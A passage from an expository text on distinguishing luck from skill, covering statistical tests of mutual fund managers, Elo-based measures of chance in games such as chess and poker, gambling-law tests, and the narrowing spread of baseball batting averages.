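Instead of asking whether winners repeat, a researcher can use each fund's full history and ask whether the best records are better than luck would produce in a field of that size. This requires a simulated world in which the funds resemble real ones but nobody has skill. Fama and French built theirs from 3,156 funds and 273 months of returns:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha, the part of its average return that the benchmark doesn't explain.
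2. Subtract that alpha from the fund's returns in every month, which leaves a fund with the same ups and downs and no edge.
3. Draw 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund.
4. Estimate every fund's alpha again on the drawn months, and divide it by its margin of error to get a *t*-statistic, which measures how far the alpha stands out from luck.
5. Rank the *t*-statistics, repeat the draw 10,000 times, and compare the average ranking with the real one.

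Using the same months for every fund keeps their shared luck in the simulation. At selected places in the ranking, Fama and French found these *t*-statistics:

| Place in the ranking | Simulated, no skill | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (poor) | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
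| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank, and only about the top 3 percent matched them. Funds near the 90th percentile beat the benchmark by more than 3.3 percent a year over their time in the data, but most were probably just lucky. Before fees, real results were spread more widely than simulated ones at both ends, so some managers pick stocks better than chance and others worse.

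Fama and French estimated how much skill would produce the wider ranking by giving the simulated funds true alphas drawn from a bell curve and varying its width. A standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year before fees fitted best, and values between 0.75 and 1.75 were plausible. The average standard error of one fund's alpha was 3.4 points, so skill accounts for about 12% of the variance in estimated alphas (1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.12).

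The shrinkage rule from sports also applies to funds once the spread of skill is known. For a fund with a volatility of 5 percent and a skill spread of 1.25 percent, luck and skill count equally after (5 ÷ 1.25)² = 16 years, compared with about 10 games for an NBA team. If such a fund has beaten its benchmark by 4 percent a year for 8 years before fees, the best estimate of its true edge is 8/(8 + 16) of that, or 1.3 percent a year. Fees of 1 percent would leave the investor with 0.3 percent.

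Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006) had used a similar simulation in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They studied 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. By luck alone, nine should have beaten their benchmarks by more than 10 percent a year after costs, but 29 did. They concluded that a sizable minority of managers earn more than enough to cover their costs and that the top tenth's advantage persists.

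Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams simulate luck. Kosowski and colleagues drew each fund's luck separately in their main tests, which removes some of the luck that funds share and makes extreme records look rarer than they are. The 95th percentile of real fund performance beat more than 99 percent of their simulations. When Fama and French redid the test on the same period, drawing the same months for every fund, the figure fell to 82 percent. It fell to 68 percent when they also used their own rules for including funds.

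The results also depend on the period studied. Timothy Riley reproduced the original result for 1975–2002 but did not find enough skill to cover costs in 2003–2017, according to *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?*, a summary of his replication by the asset manager Alpha Architect. In Britain, Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) ran both kinds of simulation and found in each that the average stock fund manager failed to beat the benchmark after fees.

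Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the two methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds had skill. When no funds had skill, the method of Kosowski and colleagues should have falsely detected it in 5 percent of tests, but it did so in 8.5 to 23 percent, depending on which part of the ranking Harvey and Liu examined. Fama and French's method tended to miss real skill. Harvey and Liu gave 5 percent of the funds a yearly edge of three-quarters of their volatility, which by the formula above takes about seven years to detect. Over five-year samples, the method detected the presence of skill at most 15 percent of the time.

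The cause was funds with short histories. When the random draw includes only a dozen of a fund's months, it can produce a huge *t*-statistic by chance. These extreme values make results in the simulation without skill more spread out than real results, so skilled funds no longer stand out. Harvey and Liu recommend keeping the shared months but using only funds with at least 60 months of data, or discarding implausible *t*-statistics from the simulation. Even with full records, the chance of detecting the skill in the five-year samples rose only to 22 percent. With these corrections, they put the amount of outperformance between the two earlier estimates. Anyone who runs such a simulation can check it the same way, by planting a known amount of skill and counting how often the test detects it.

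### Counting the lucky winners

A simulation can show that some funds have skill without estimating how many of the apparent winners do. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates that number with a method geneticists use when testing thousands of genes at once. Each fund gets a *p*-value, the chance that luck alone would produce an alpha at least as far from zero as the fund's own. Funds with no true alpha have *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while funds with a large true alpha, good or bad, mostly have small ones. Almost all the funds with large *p*-values therefore have no true alpha, and because that group's *p*-values are evenly spread, counting the large ones gives an estimate of the group's total size.

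Suppose that 300 of 1,000 funds have *p*-values above 0.6. Funds without alpha have *p*-values that high 40 percent of the time, so there are about 300 ÷ 0.4 = 750 of them. Call a fund a winner if its estimated alpha is positive and its *p*-value is below 0.1. About 5 percent of the 750, or 38 funds, will be winners by luck. If 60 funds qualify as winners, around 22 have skill and nearly two-thirds are lucky, but the method can't identify which are which.

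Barras, Scaillet and Wermers studied about 2,100 American funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that, after fees, 75 percent of the funds had zero alpha, 24 percent had negative alpha and 0.6 percent had positive alpha, which indicates skill. The skilled share had been about 14 percent in 1990. The decline could mean that managers had become more alike or that many new funds had diluted the good ones.

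The method's weak point is its assumption that funds with large *p*-values have no alpha. A fund with a true edge of 2 percent and a standard error of 3.4 percent has an expected *t*-statistic of only 0.6, so it will often have a large *p*-value. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with alphas of plus or minus 2 percent and found that the method classed 65 percent of them as having none. In a later reply, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers extended the data to 2018 and put that share at about a third. At either rate, the estimate that 0.6 percent of funds are skilled is probably too low, and the 75 percent classed as having no alpha include some whose skill or incompetence is too slight to detect.

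### Skill that returns don't reveal

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green raised a more basic objection to all three tests. Investors put money into good funds. A manager has only so many good ideas, and trading large sums moves prices against the buyer, so a fund's percentage return falls as it grows. Money keeps arriving until the fund's expected return after costs is no better than an index fund's. Past winners then stop winning, even though their managers are as skilled as before.

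Suppose a manager can find $10 million a year in mispriced stocks and charges a 1 percent fee. With $200 million to invest, she beats the market by 5 percent before the fee and 4 percent after it. Investors see this and add money. When the fund reaches $1 billion, the same $10 million is only a 1 percent edge, which the fee cancels. She no longer beats the market after the fee, so a persistence test doesn't detect her skill. Using returns before fees only partly solves this, because that edge has also fallen, from 5 percent to 1 percent.

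Fama and French reject the model's predictions. In Berk and Green's model, every active fund has an expected alpha of zero after costs, but in the data most funds are below zero. The model also gives every active fund a positive alpha before costs, but active investors as a group can't beat the market even then. Fama and French find that large funds have less extreme good records than the full sample, as the model implies. But the large funds' bad records are just as extreme, although investors should have withdrawn their money from the bad funds. These are strong objections to the exact model, but weaker ones to the narrower point about inference, which requires only that money follows good records and that size reduces returns. Kosowski and colleagues found that performance persisted in the top tenth of funds, which they suggest means this process is slow.

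Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore measure skill in dollars. A fund's value added is its return above the benchmark before fees, multiplied by the money it manages. The manager in the example adds $10 million a year whether the fund beats the benchmark by 5 percent on $200 million or by 1 percent on $1 billion. Their benchmark is made up of Vanguard index funds that savers could have bought at the time.

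By this measure the average fund added about $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars. More than half of funds lost value, but the better managers ran most of the money, so the total was positive. Differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years. Funds that earned more in fees went on to add more value, which suggests investors can recognise skill and reward it with larger funds.

Value added is no less noisy than percentage returns. If luck moves the $1 billion fund's yearly return by 5 percentage points, it moves the value added by $50 million, five times what the manager's skill contributes, so it still takes a century of returns to distinguish her skill from luck. A very large fund with a few lucky years can also dominate an average across funds, so the average is worth recalculating without the largest ones. In the example, the manager keeps the $10 million a year she gains from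 other investors, and the savers in her fund do no better than they would in an index fund.

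## Measuring chance in games

A fund produces only one annual result each year, but one poker player in the data below finished 7,531 matches in about two years. Records that long can reveal small differences in skill. Teams in a sports league play about the same number of games against much the same opponents, so their win percentages are comparable. But card players decide how often to play and against whom, so a mediocre player who seeks out beginners can have a better record than an excellent one who doesn't. To compare card players, we need a rating that takes the strength of their opponents into account.

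### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the best-known rating of this kind. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected score of a match, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a lead of 100 points the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.56 = 0.64. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 gives 0.91, although the formula is less reliable for very large gaps. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction.

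After each match, both ratings move according to how far the result differed from the prediction:

new rating = old rating + *k* × (actual score − expected score)

The update factor *k* sets how fast ratings move. Suppose *k* is 20 and a player leads her opponent by 100 points. She gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points if she wins and loses 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points if she is beaten, while her opponent's rating moves the same amount the other way. If she wins 64 percent of these matches, as the formula predicts, the gains and losses cancel and the gap stays near 100. If she wins 70 percent, she gains 1.2 points a match on average at first, and the gap grows to about 147, where the formula predicts 70 percent.

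In a game of pure chance, everyone wins half their matches in the long run, so players' ratings stay close to where they started. In a game of skill, the best players keep winning until their ratings are hundreds of points above the rest. The standard deviation of the ratings therefore estimates the spread of skill, on a scale that converts directly into winning chances. When the spread is wide, the stronger player is often a heavy favourite, but when it is narrow, even the best player is only slightly more likely to win than to lose.

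### Fitting the ratings to each game

Chess federations choose *k* by convention, and a value that suits chess would make poker ratings swing wildly after every lucky win. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, let the data choose it instead. For each game they:

1. gave every player a starting rating of 0 and put the matches in order of date;
2. picked a value of *k* and went through the matches, predicting each result from the two ratings at that point and then updating them;
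3. averaged the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores;
4. repeated this with other values of *k* and kept the one with the smallest average error;
5. calculated the standard deviation of the final ratings among "regulars", the players with at least 25 matches.

The average in the third step works like a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts (lower is better). The ratings overreact to luck if *k* is too large and are slow to reflect real differences if it is too small. The best *k* was 104 for the board game Go, 57 for chess and only 4.9 for two-player poker. Always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 in a game without draws. The best-fitting ratings lowered that to 0.192 in Go, but only to 0.247 in poker.

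Duersch and colleagues measure skill by the standard deviation of ratings. Using *k* itself would be simpler, but the best *k* also depends on how quickly players learn a game and on how many matches the data contain. They argue that the standard deviation avoids both problems. To check that it falls to about zero when there is no skill, they replaced every result in three of their datasets with a coin flip. Among regulars, the standard deviation was less than 0.6 points in all three.

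The chess data cover 4.25 million tournament matches played by about 234,000 people between 2000 and 2016, excluding the faster forms of the game. The two-player poker data cover 191,704 online tournaments of no-limit Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, with a $3.50 entry fee. Both players start with the same number of chips and play until one has them all, and each tournament counts as one match. Duersch and colleagues also used 222,334 Go matches from a website, 614,714 men's tennis matches, and card, dice and puzzle games from a European site where people play for money.

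### Chess with coin flips

A spread of ratings can show that one game involves more skill than another, but not whether a game is mostly skill. To test that, Duersch and colleagues built a game that is half chance, which they called "50%-chess". They replaced a randomly chosen half of the results in the chess data with random outcomes, which were draws as often as in real chess, and fitted new ratings. They also simulated a "50%-deterministic" game, in which half of the matches always go to the better player and coin flips decide the rest.

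| Game | Spread of ratings | Winning chance against a player one standard deviation weaker | Winning chance of a top-1% player against a bottom-1% player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83% | 99.9% |
| Tennis | 218.8 | 78% | 99.7% |
| Chess | 171.7 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 50%-deterministic | 122.8 | 67% | 95% |
| Tetris (two players) | 95.7 | 63% | 94% |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56% | 79% |
| Skat | 29.4 | 54% | 70% |
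| Backgammon | 24.8 | 54% | 69% |
| Poker (two players) | 22.9 | 53% | 67% |
| Crazy eights (two players) | 15.2 | 52% | 60% |

Duersch and colleagues class poker, backgammon and the German card game skat as mostly chance because their player ratings are less spread out than those in "50%-chess", in which coin flips replace half of the results. To make chess ratings as narrowly spread as poker ratings, they had to replace about three results in four. For a deterministic game, which the better player always wins, they had to replace about 85 percent.

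The 50%-chess spread is much less than 86, which is half the chess spread. Part of the reason is that a player who scored 0.73 against a given opponent scores only 0.61 when a coin decides half the matches, and the Elo formula converts that to a gap of 81 points instead of 172. The rest of the drop probably comes from the smaller update factor, 12 instead of 57, which moves ratings away from zero so slowly that many players never reach their true level. Among players with at least 100 matches, the 50%-chess spread rises to 56.8.

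Including people who have played few matches also makes poker players look more alike than they are. The poker spread is 6.1 for everyone who ever played, 22.9 for regulars and 30.8 for players with at least 100 matches. All three figures are well below the spread for 50%-chess, so the choice of cutoff doesn't change poker's classification.

Poker still involves some skill. Duersch and colleagues tested how well a player's average score in earlier matches predicted the next result. A poker player with a past average of 0.60 could expect to score 0.018 more in the next match than one with a past average of 0.50. The difference was 0.044 in chess and 0.066 in Go. Even the smallest effect, in crazy eights, was much larger than chance would produce in that many matches.

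### Making a living from a small edge

Many people play poker for a living, and one of the three economists paid for his studies that way. This seems odd if coin flips could replace three-quarters of the results. Duersch and colleagues give two explanations.

Online professionals often play for many hours a day and at several tables at once, so a small edge adds up. Suppose two players pay $3.50 each and the site keeps 4 percent, leaving $6.72 for the winner. A player then needs to win 52.1 percent of matches to break even. Someone one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 53.3 percent and earns about 8 cents a match on average.

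The other is the choice of opponents. The average rating difference between two poker players in a match was 1.32 times the standard deviation of the ratings, compared with 0.66 times in chess. If players paired up at random and their ratings followed a bell curve, the average difference would be about 1.13 times the standard deviation. Chess players look for worthy opponents, and organisers often pair competitors who are doing about equally well. Poker players look for weak players, whom they call "fish", and some buy statistics on opponents or collect them with tracking software.

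With the same fee, a player in the top 1 percent of regulars (a rating of 81) earns about 42 cents a match against opponents one standard deviation above zero, and 63 cents against opponents at zero. Picking the weaker opponents raises her income by half, but forty matches a day against them would still earn her only about $25, so a professional needs higher stakes or many more matches.

### Who plays, and for how long

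Duersch and colleagues point out that their method would classify chess as a game of chance if everyone in the data played equally well, since no rating would move far from zero. Their method measures the spread of skill in one population, which, as in golf, depends on who enters. This may partly explain Go's lead over chess, because the Go data come from an open website that attracts complete beginners as well as experts, while the chess data come from tournament players.

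A population can also split into groups that never play each other. If masters play only masters and beginners play only beginners, the best beginner gets about the same rating as the best master, because both win most of their matches. The spread of ratings is then narrower than the spread of skill. A few matches between the groups can correct this, so the number of such matches is worth checking before trusting a narrow spread.

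The rules of a match matter as well, as Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, found by applying the same method to five sets of two-player tournaments from one site:

| Version | Entry fee | Regulars | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, regular speed | $3.50 | 153 | 28.6 |
| Texas Hold'em, regular speed | $3.50 | 1,883 | 22.9 |
| Omaha, hyper-turbo | $3.50 | 2,950 | 6.7 |
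| Texas Hold'em, hyper-turbo | $3.50 | 5,117 | 5.4 |
| Texas Hold'em, hyper-turbo | $60 | 617 | 4.8 |

In Omaha, each player gets four private cards instead of two, which makes hands harder to evaluate. The difference between the two games is small, though, and the regular-speed Omaha figure comes from only 153 players. Speed matters far more. Hyper-turbo players start with 500 chips instead of 1,500 and have less time for each decision, so a few hands often settle the match. That cuts the spread of ratings by about three-quarters, though Lambrecht couldn't tell how much of the drop came from fewer chips and how much from time pressure.

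The $60 tournaments have the same rules as the $3.50 ones but a slightly narrower spread, 4.8 instead of 5.4. Lambrecht suggests that people who feel ready for higher stakes have more experience and play closer to the best possible strategy, which leaves less difference between them. That would be an example of the paradox of skill, but the change in spread is too small to support a firm conclusion. In fixed-limit Hold'em, the rules cap every bet and matches last longer. Players with more than 25 matches of this game had a spread of 55.8, above the 50%-chess line, but there were fewer than 40 of them, so this is only weak evidence that some forms of poker might pass the test.

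The conclusion can even reverse depending on how a single result is defined. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* examined single hands between professionals and a poker program and concluded that the cards dealt have very little influence on the outcome. It compared the variation in expected profit due to the cards with the total variation in profit, which also includes the effects of the players' own bets, such as a bluff that happens to work. Elo ratings treat such a bluff as luck unless the player can keep profiting from bluffs. The results are compatible, but only the Elo result measures lasting differences between players.

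Elo ratings also have no built-in measure of uncertainty, as *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) notes. A rating based on 25 poker matches counts as much toward the spread of ratings as one based on 2,500. The later Glicko system gives each rating a margin of error, which would help to distinguish average players from those who have played too few matches to judge.

Edelkamp (2021), in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, objects that Duersch and colleagues used few skat matches and ignored the cards each player received. His own ratings correct for the deal, so a player gets less credit for winning with a strong hand. This is a good way to rank players sooner, because it removes some of the luck from each result. But it doesn't help measure how much luck a game contains, because the deal is part of that luck.

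### Whether a percentage of luck means anything

The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) rejects the question of how much of backgammon is luck, on the grounds that no experiment could show whether 80 percent or 90 percent is closer. This objection is right about percentages given without a definition, but it is weaker when the method of measurement is stated. For example, the claim that poker resembles chess with three-quarters of the results replaced by coin flips is about the spread of ratings, so new data could contradict it. That claim applies only to particular players and a particular kind of match.

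The Gammon Press counts levels of skill instead of giving a percentage. Its scale runs from the best player in the world down to a complete beginner, with each player beating the next 75 percent of the time. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number". The article gives Go 40, chess 14, Scrabble 10, and backgammon, no-limit Hold'em and checkers 8 each, but the author calls the chart rough and has real experience only of chess, backgammon and poker.

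We can make a similar count from the ratings. In the Elo formula, a 75 percent chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 191 points. The gap between the lowest-rated and highest-rated regulars is 1,630 points in chess, or 8.5 steps of that size, and 222 points in two-player poker, or 1.2 steps. Poker therefore has about a seventh as many levels as chess by this count, but more than half as many by the Gammon Press count. The main reason is probably that the Gammon Press assumes contests of four to five hours, while the tournaments in the data are much shorter. The regulars also don't include complete beginners.

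Checkers and backgammon get the same complexity number, although checkers has no dice. Elo ratings have the same limitation, because a narrow spread can come from a simple game as well as from a random one. *Ludometrics* classifies tic-tac-toe separately, as low in both luck and skill. Competent players always draw, so their ratings would bunch together as tightly as if they were flipping coins. Simplicity may also explain the narrow spread in the site's version of the dice game Yahtzee. Both players get identical rolls, yet the spread is only 20.8, lower than in poker. A high rate of draws or identical scores is a sign that a game is too simple to separate its players.

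### Chess as the yardstick

The meaning of the 50 percent line depends on which game makes up the other half. Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill* shows this with two invented games. In both, chance settles half of the matches immediately, and in the rest the players draw colours at random and play on. In one game, they play a chess ending of king and rook against king, which White always wins, so each player wins half the time regardless of skill. In the other, they play a full match of Go, and the more experienced player wins 75 percent of all matches.

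In the real data, the choice of benchmark also changes the result for two-player Tetris, whose spread of 95.7 is well above that of 50%-chess but below that of the 50%-deterministic game. None of the three versions of poker that Duersch and colleagues studied passes either benchmark, so the verdict on that kind of poker is fairly safe. They say that any share of chess, or another game such as Go, could serve as the benchmark instead.

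The Elo formula also does not hold for games with coin-flip noise. It allows winning chances up to 100 percent, but in 50%-chess nobody can win more than 75 percent of the time, however large the skill gap. When Duersch and colleagues refitted the ratings with a formula that includes this cap, the winning chance of a player one standard deviation better than their opponent rose only from 56.4 to 56.7 percent.

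*Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) also uses chess as its benchmark, but gives each game a distribution of skill scores instead of a single number. It finds a substantial benefit from skill in rummy, which Duersch and colleagues put below 50%-chess. Its rummy data come from Games24x7, a company that runs rummy games. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a game can reward skill and still be decided mostly by chance.

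### Chance and skill in gambling law

These measurements matter in court because many countries restrict games of chance played for money but not games of skill. A United States federal law on internet gambling, for example, covers prizes whose winning is "predominantly subject to chance". American state courts use three tests, which Illinois Supreme Court's *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (2020) sets out:

- Under the predominant factor test, which most courts use, a contest is gambling if chance does more than skill to determine the result.
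- Under the material element test, it is gambling if chance matters to a material degree, even if skill matters more.
- Under the any chance test, any element of chance makes it gambling.

The case concerned daily fantasy sports, in which each player picks a team of real athletes and scores points for how they perform that day. Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 to play one basketball contest on the site FanDuel. Wu won and received $200, and FanDuel kept $18. At those prices a player has to win 54.5 percent of contests to break even. Dew-Becker sued to recover his loss, arguing that the contest was an illegal bet. The court adopted the predominant factor test because every contest involves some chance and nobody can say objectively how much chance is "material". It decided that skill predominates in these contests, so Dew-Becker couldn't recover the money.

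The court relied on published studies, particularly *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018). FanDuel supplied the data and part of the funding for that study but had no editorial control. According to Nautilus' *Are Fantasy Sports Really Gambling*, FanDuel approached one of the researchers, Anette Hosoi of MIT, in 2015. Justice Karmeier dissented, partly because neither side had presented the studies, so nobody had been able to cross-examine their authors.

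The statistics measure skill over a season, but Dew-Becker and Wu played a single contest. The judges didn't discuss this difference. Getty and colleagues compared players' win rates in the first and second halves of a season. Their measure, R*, is 0 if the halves are as unrelated as luck would make them and 1 if they match perfectly. It works out to be skill's share of the variance in whole-season records, so it rises with the number of contests. In fantasy basketball, it reached one half among players with at least about five games. By the formula from the first section, skill would then account for at most about a sixth of the variance in a single contest.

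The court instead quoted the finding that "skill is always the dominant factor" in basketball contests. That finding came from another calculation, in which Getty and colleagues allowed only two possibilities, pure luck and pure skill. A record of 550 wins in 1,000 contests is about six times as likely under their model of pure skill as under coin flips, so it counts as strong evidence for skill even though luck decides most of those contests. The calculation can rule out pure luck, but it can't show that skill predominates.

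New York uses the material element test. *Daily Fantasy Sports Decisions Risk Clouding Legal Landscape* (Dreyer, 2020) contrasts the Illinois decision with *White v. Cuomo*, in which a New York appeals court had ruled two months earlier that fantasy contests were gambling. The New York court accepted that teams picked by contestants beat randomly chosen ones, but under its test this wasn't enough to show that the contests weren't gambling. New York's highest court reversed the ruling in 2022. As the statistics magazine CHANCE points out, a "material degree" of chance could describe every game.

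The number of matches in a contest can decide a legal case. In 2012, a federal judge in New York ruled that poker is mainly a game of skill when people play enough hands, as they easily do in tournaments. An appeals court overturned the ruling the next year because it read the gambling statute as covering poker regardless of skill.

Bewersdorff proposes a test that doesn't need a skill scale. If chance decides more than half of the matches in a fair two-player game, each player wins half of those, so even a perfect player can't win more than 75 percent overall. A game in which the better of two players wins more than 75 percent must therefore depend mostly on skill. Chess easily passes this test, but a single poker tournament doesn't, since even a top-1-percent regular beats a bottom-1-percent one only 67 percent of the time. A game that fails may still depend mostly on skill, because the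 two players compared might be too evenly matched for either to reach 75 percent. The result also depends on which players a court allows in the comparison, and German courts consider only average players.

German law treats skat as a game of skill and poker as a game of chance, legal for money only in state-approved casinos. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) traces the distinction to a 1906 court decision. The courts count skat as a game of skill when people play at least 36 rounds in a tournament, but the online matches that Duersch and colleagues rated lasted 3 to 12 rounds. In those matches, the spread of ratings was 29.4 for skat and 22.9 for two-player poker.

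## Testing whether luck matters more as competitors improve

The spread of ratings in a game shows how much its players differ during one period. To test the paradox of skill, we need to know how that spread changes over time.

The skill share doesn't change when every competitor improves equally, as the card example showed. But if the variance of skill falls from 4 to 1 while the variance of luck stays at 1, the share falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Improvement therefore produces the paradox only when it makes competitors' skill levels converge.

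Popular statements of the paradox often blur a rise in average skill with a narrowing of its spread. In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin defined the paradox as luck becoming more important "as skill improves", and only later explained that the standard deviation of skill had narrowed. He opens his essay, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *From the Vaults* (2013), by claiming that greater skill increases the dependence on luck. Mauboussin and Callahan define the paradox more carefully, as a situation in which skill is high but uniform among competitors.

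Competitors can also converge without improving. In *The Success Equation Book Review*, a critique of Mauboussin's book, Nelson (2020) gives the example of a children's baseball league in which nobody is strong enough to hit a home run, so everyone's total is zero and there is no spread. A full test of the paradox therefore has to check whether competitors got better as well as more alike, and whether luck shrank along with the differences in skill.

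### The test at two dates

The test applies the subtraction used for league tables to results from two dates, with the same measure of results and the same rule for which competitors count. It then compares the spread of skill at each date and the share of the variation in results that comes from skill.

Each at-bat is a trial that ends in a hit or an out. For a .260 hitter with 500 at-bats, the standard deviation due to luck is therefore √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 500) = 0.0196, or about 20 points (thousandths). *能力のパラドックス(2)* (2013), a Japanese translation of an essay by Mauboussin that also quotes the English, gives the standard deviation of batting averages as 0.0326 in the 1940s, when Williams hit .406, and 0.0274 in the 2000s.

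| | 1940s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of batting averages | 0.0326 | 0.0274 |
| Luck over 500 at-bats | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Skill spread | 0.0260 | 0.0191 |
| Skill share | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The spread of results fell by 16 percent, but the spread of skill fell by 27 percent because luck stayed the same. On these figures, the paradox holds for hitters. Mauboussin calculates that hitting .380 in 2011 was equivalent to Williams's .406 in 1941. *Using Z-Scores to Measure Player Performance* (Alter, 2025) makes a similar comparison by counting how many standard deviations a hitter was above his league's average. Williams was 3.76 standard deviations above, while Luis Arraez, who hit only .354 in 2023, was 3.86 above.

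The result depends on who counts as a regular hitter. Palmer ran the same subtraction on every player with at least 300 plate appearances in a season, using their actual at-bats, and found a skill spread of 30 points in 1901–10, 22 in 1941–50, 18 in 2001–10 and 21 in 2011–16. The big fall had happened by Williams's era, and the spread in 2011–16 was almost the same as in 1941–50. Rounding and sampling error can each move these estimates by about a point, so the early fall is much too large to be chance, but the later changes are harder to interpret.

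An easy mistake is to assume too many at-bats, which makes luck look smaller than it was. Palmer's regulars had somewhat fewer than 500, so he puts luck at 21 points, which changes the skill shares in the table above to 0.59 and 0.41. Another is to compare seasons of different lengths. Alter finds a much wider spread of batting averages in the Negro Leagues, the separate leagues for Black players, than in the white major leagues of the same years. But Negro League seasons were short, and he included anyone with 100 plate appearances. Over 100 at-bats, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 44 points, more than the total spread among Palmer's regulars. A sign of either mistake is that the spread falls sharply when the minimum number of at-bats goes up.

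### Gould and the .400 hitter

Before he had calculated standard deviations, Gould argued in *Losing the Edge* that a league-leading batting average is the edge of a distribution. If the distribution narrows, the highest averages move closer to the mean, even if the best hitters are as good as ever. Most other explanations treated the disappearance of .400 hitters as a separate puzzle and attributed it to relief pitchers, night games or a decline in character.

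If the distribution of batting averages narrowed, the lowest should have risen toward the league average while the highest fell toward it. The other theories don't predict this. If hitting had simply become more difficult, all averages would have fallen together. Gould compared the five highest and the five lowest averages among regular players with the league average in each season. The highest were 91 points above the league average in the nineteenth century, 81 from 1901 to 1930 and 69 after that. The lowest went from 71 to 54 points below it during the nineteenth century, then to the mid-40s and later to the mid-30s.

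The bottom gap widened again in the 1970s, to 40-odd points. Gould was surprised to find only one such exception, because the leagues had grown from 16 teams to 24 in the 1960s and clubs had to employ weaker players.

Convergence is only part of the explanation, because the league average also matters. Dan Fox calculates in Baseball Prospectus that a .400 average was 2.7 standard deviations above the typical regular's average in the 1920s and 3.98 above it in the 1990s. But regulars also hit .300 on average in the 1920s, against .276 in the 1990s. In Palmer's figures, the distance to .400 grew from 2.9 standard deviations to 4.0. If the average had stayed at .300 and only the spread had changed, the distance would have been 3.2. So convergence accounts for roughly a third of the change between those decades, and lower batting averages account for the rest.

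A fairer comparison uses two periods with nearly the same average. Palmer's regulars hit .272 in 1911–20 and .273 in 1941–50, while the standard deviation fell from 36 points to 30. That moved .400 from 3.6 standard deviations above the average to 4.2, making it more than ten times rarer on a bell curve. Miceli (2005), in *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball*, counts four .400 seasons in the earlier decade and only Williams's in the later one. Those are small numbers, but the calculation supports Gould's view that a narrower spread by itself can make .400 hitters disappear.

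### Why hitters became more alike

One of Gould's two reasons for the narrowing was that players settle on the best methods if a game keeps the same rules for long enough. Wee Willie Keeler hit .432 in 1897 partly because fielders hadn't yet worked out where to stand. Once every team positions its fielders well, a great hitter has fewer mistakes to exploit.

His other reason was that human ability has a limit, which he called the "right wall". As the average player approaches it, the best players have less room to stand out. For example, if the average fielder handles 90 percent of his chances cleanly, a perfect one is ten percentage points better, but that lead shrinks to two points if the average rises to 98 percent. Fox reports that fielding percentages did rise, especially between 1870 and the 1960s.

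Miceli explains the narrowing without a wall. Clubs got better at scouting and training young players, so fewer weak ones reached the major leagues. In his model, a hitter's average depends on his ability divided by the league's average ability. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 50 to 100, so that the average is 75 and the best player is 1.33 times as good as the average. If better scouting raises the minimum to 70, the average becomes 85 and the best player, though no worse than before, is only 1.18 times as good as the average. The worst player goes from 0.67 of the average to 0.82. The model produces narrowing at both ends, as Gould found, so we can't use his data to choose between Miceli's account and the wall, but the paradox holds under either.

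Rule-makers kept the league average stable by adjusting the strike zone and the height of the pitcher's mound, so its stability doesn't show that players improved. Evidence of improvement has to come from other measures, such as an index by the statistician Nate Silver that Fox describes. The index compares the results of players who stay in a league from one season to the next. If they do worse on average, the league has become harder. The index is set to 1 for the American League of 1975. It is 0.846 for the American League of 1927 and 1.167 for the National League of 2005.

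This method tends to show improvement even where there is none. Players keep their places after good seasons, so regression to the mean lowers their results the next year even if the league is no harder. Players also age. Fox says that Tango still found improvement after correcting for both effects, but at a slower rate over the last 30 to 40 years.

Pitchers' batting is a useful check on whether other hitters have improved, because clubs choose pitchers for their pitching and their hitting ability should stay roughly constant. Fox found that pitchers have hit steadily worse relative to other players since 1871. The trend briefly reversed during the Second World War, when minor-league players replaced major leaguers in military service, which suggests that it tracks the quality of play. After 1946 the decline continued at less than half the earlier rate. The spread of batting averages also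 narrowed mostly before the 1940s, so improvement and convergence slowed at about the same time.

### When the measure itself changes

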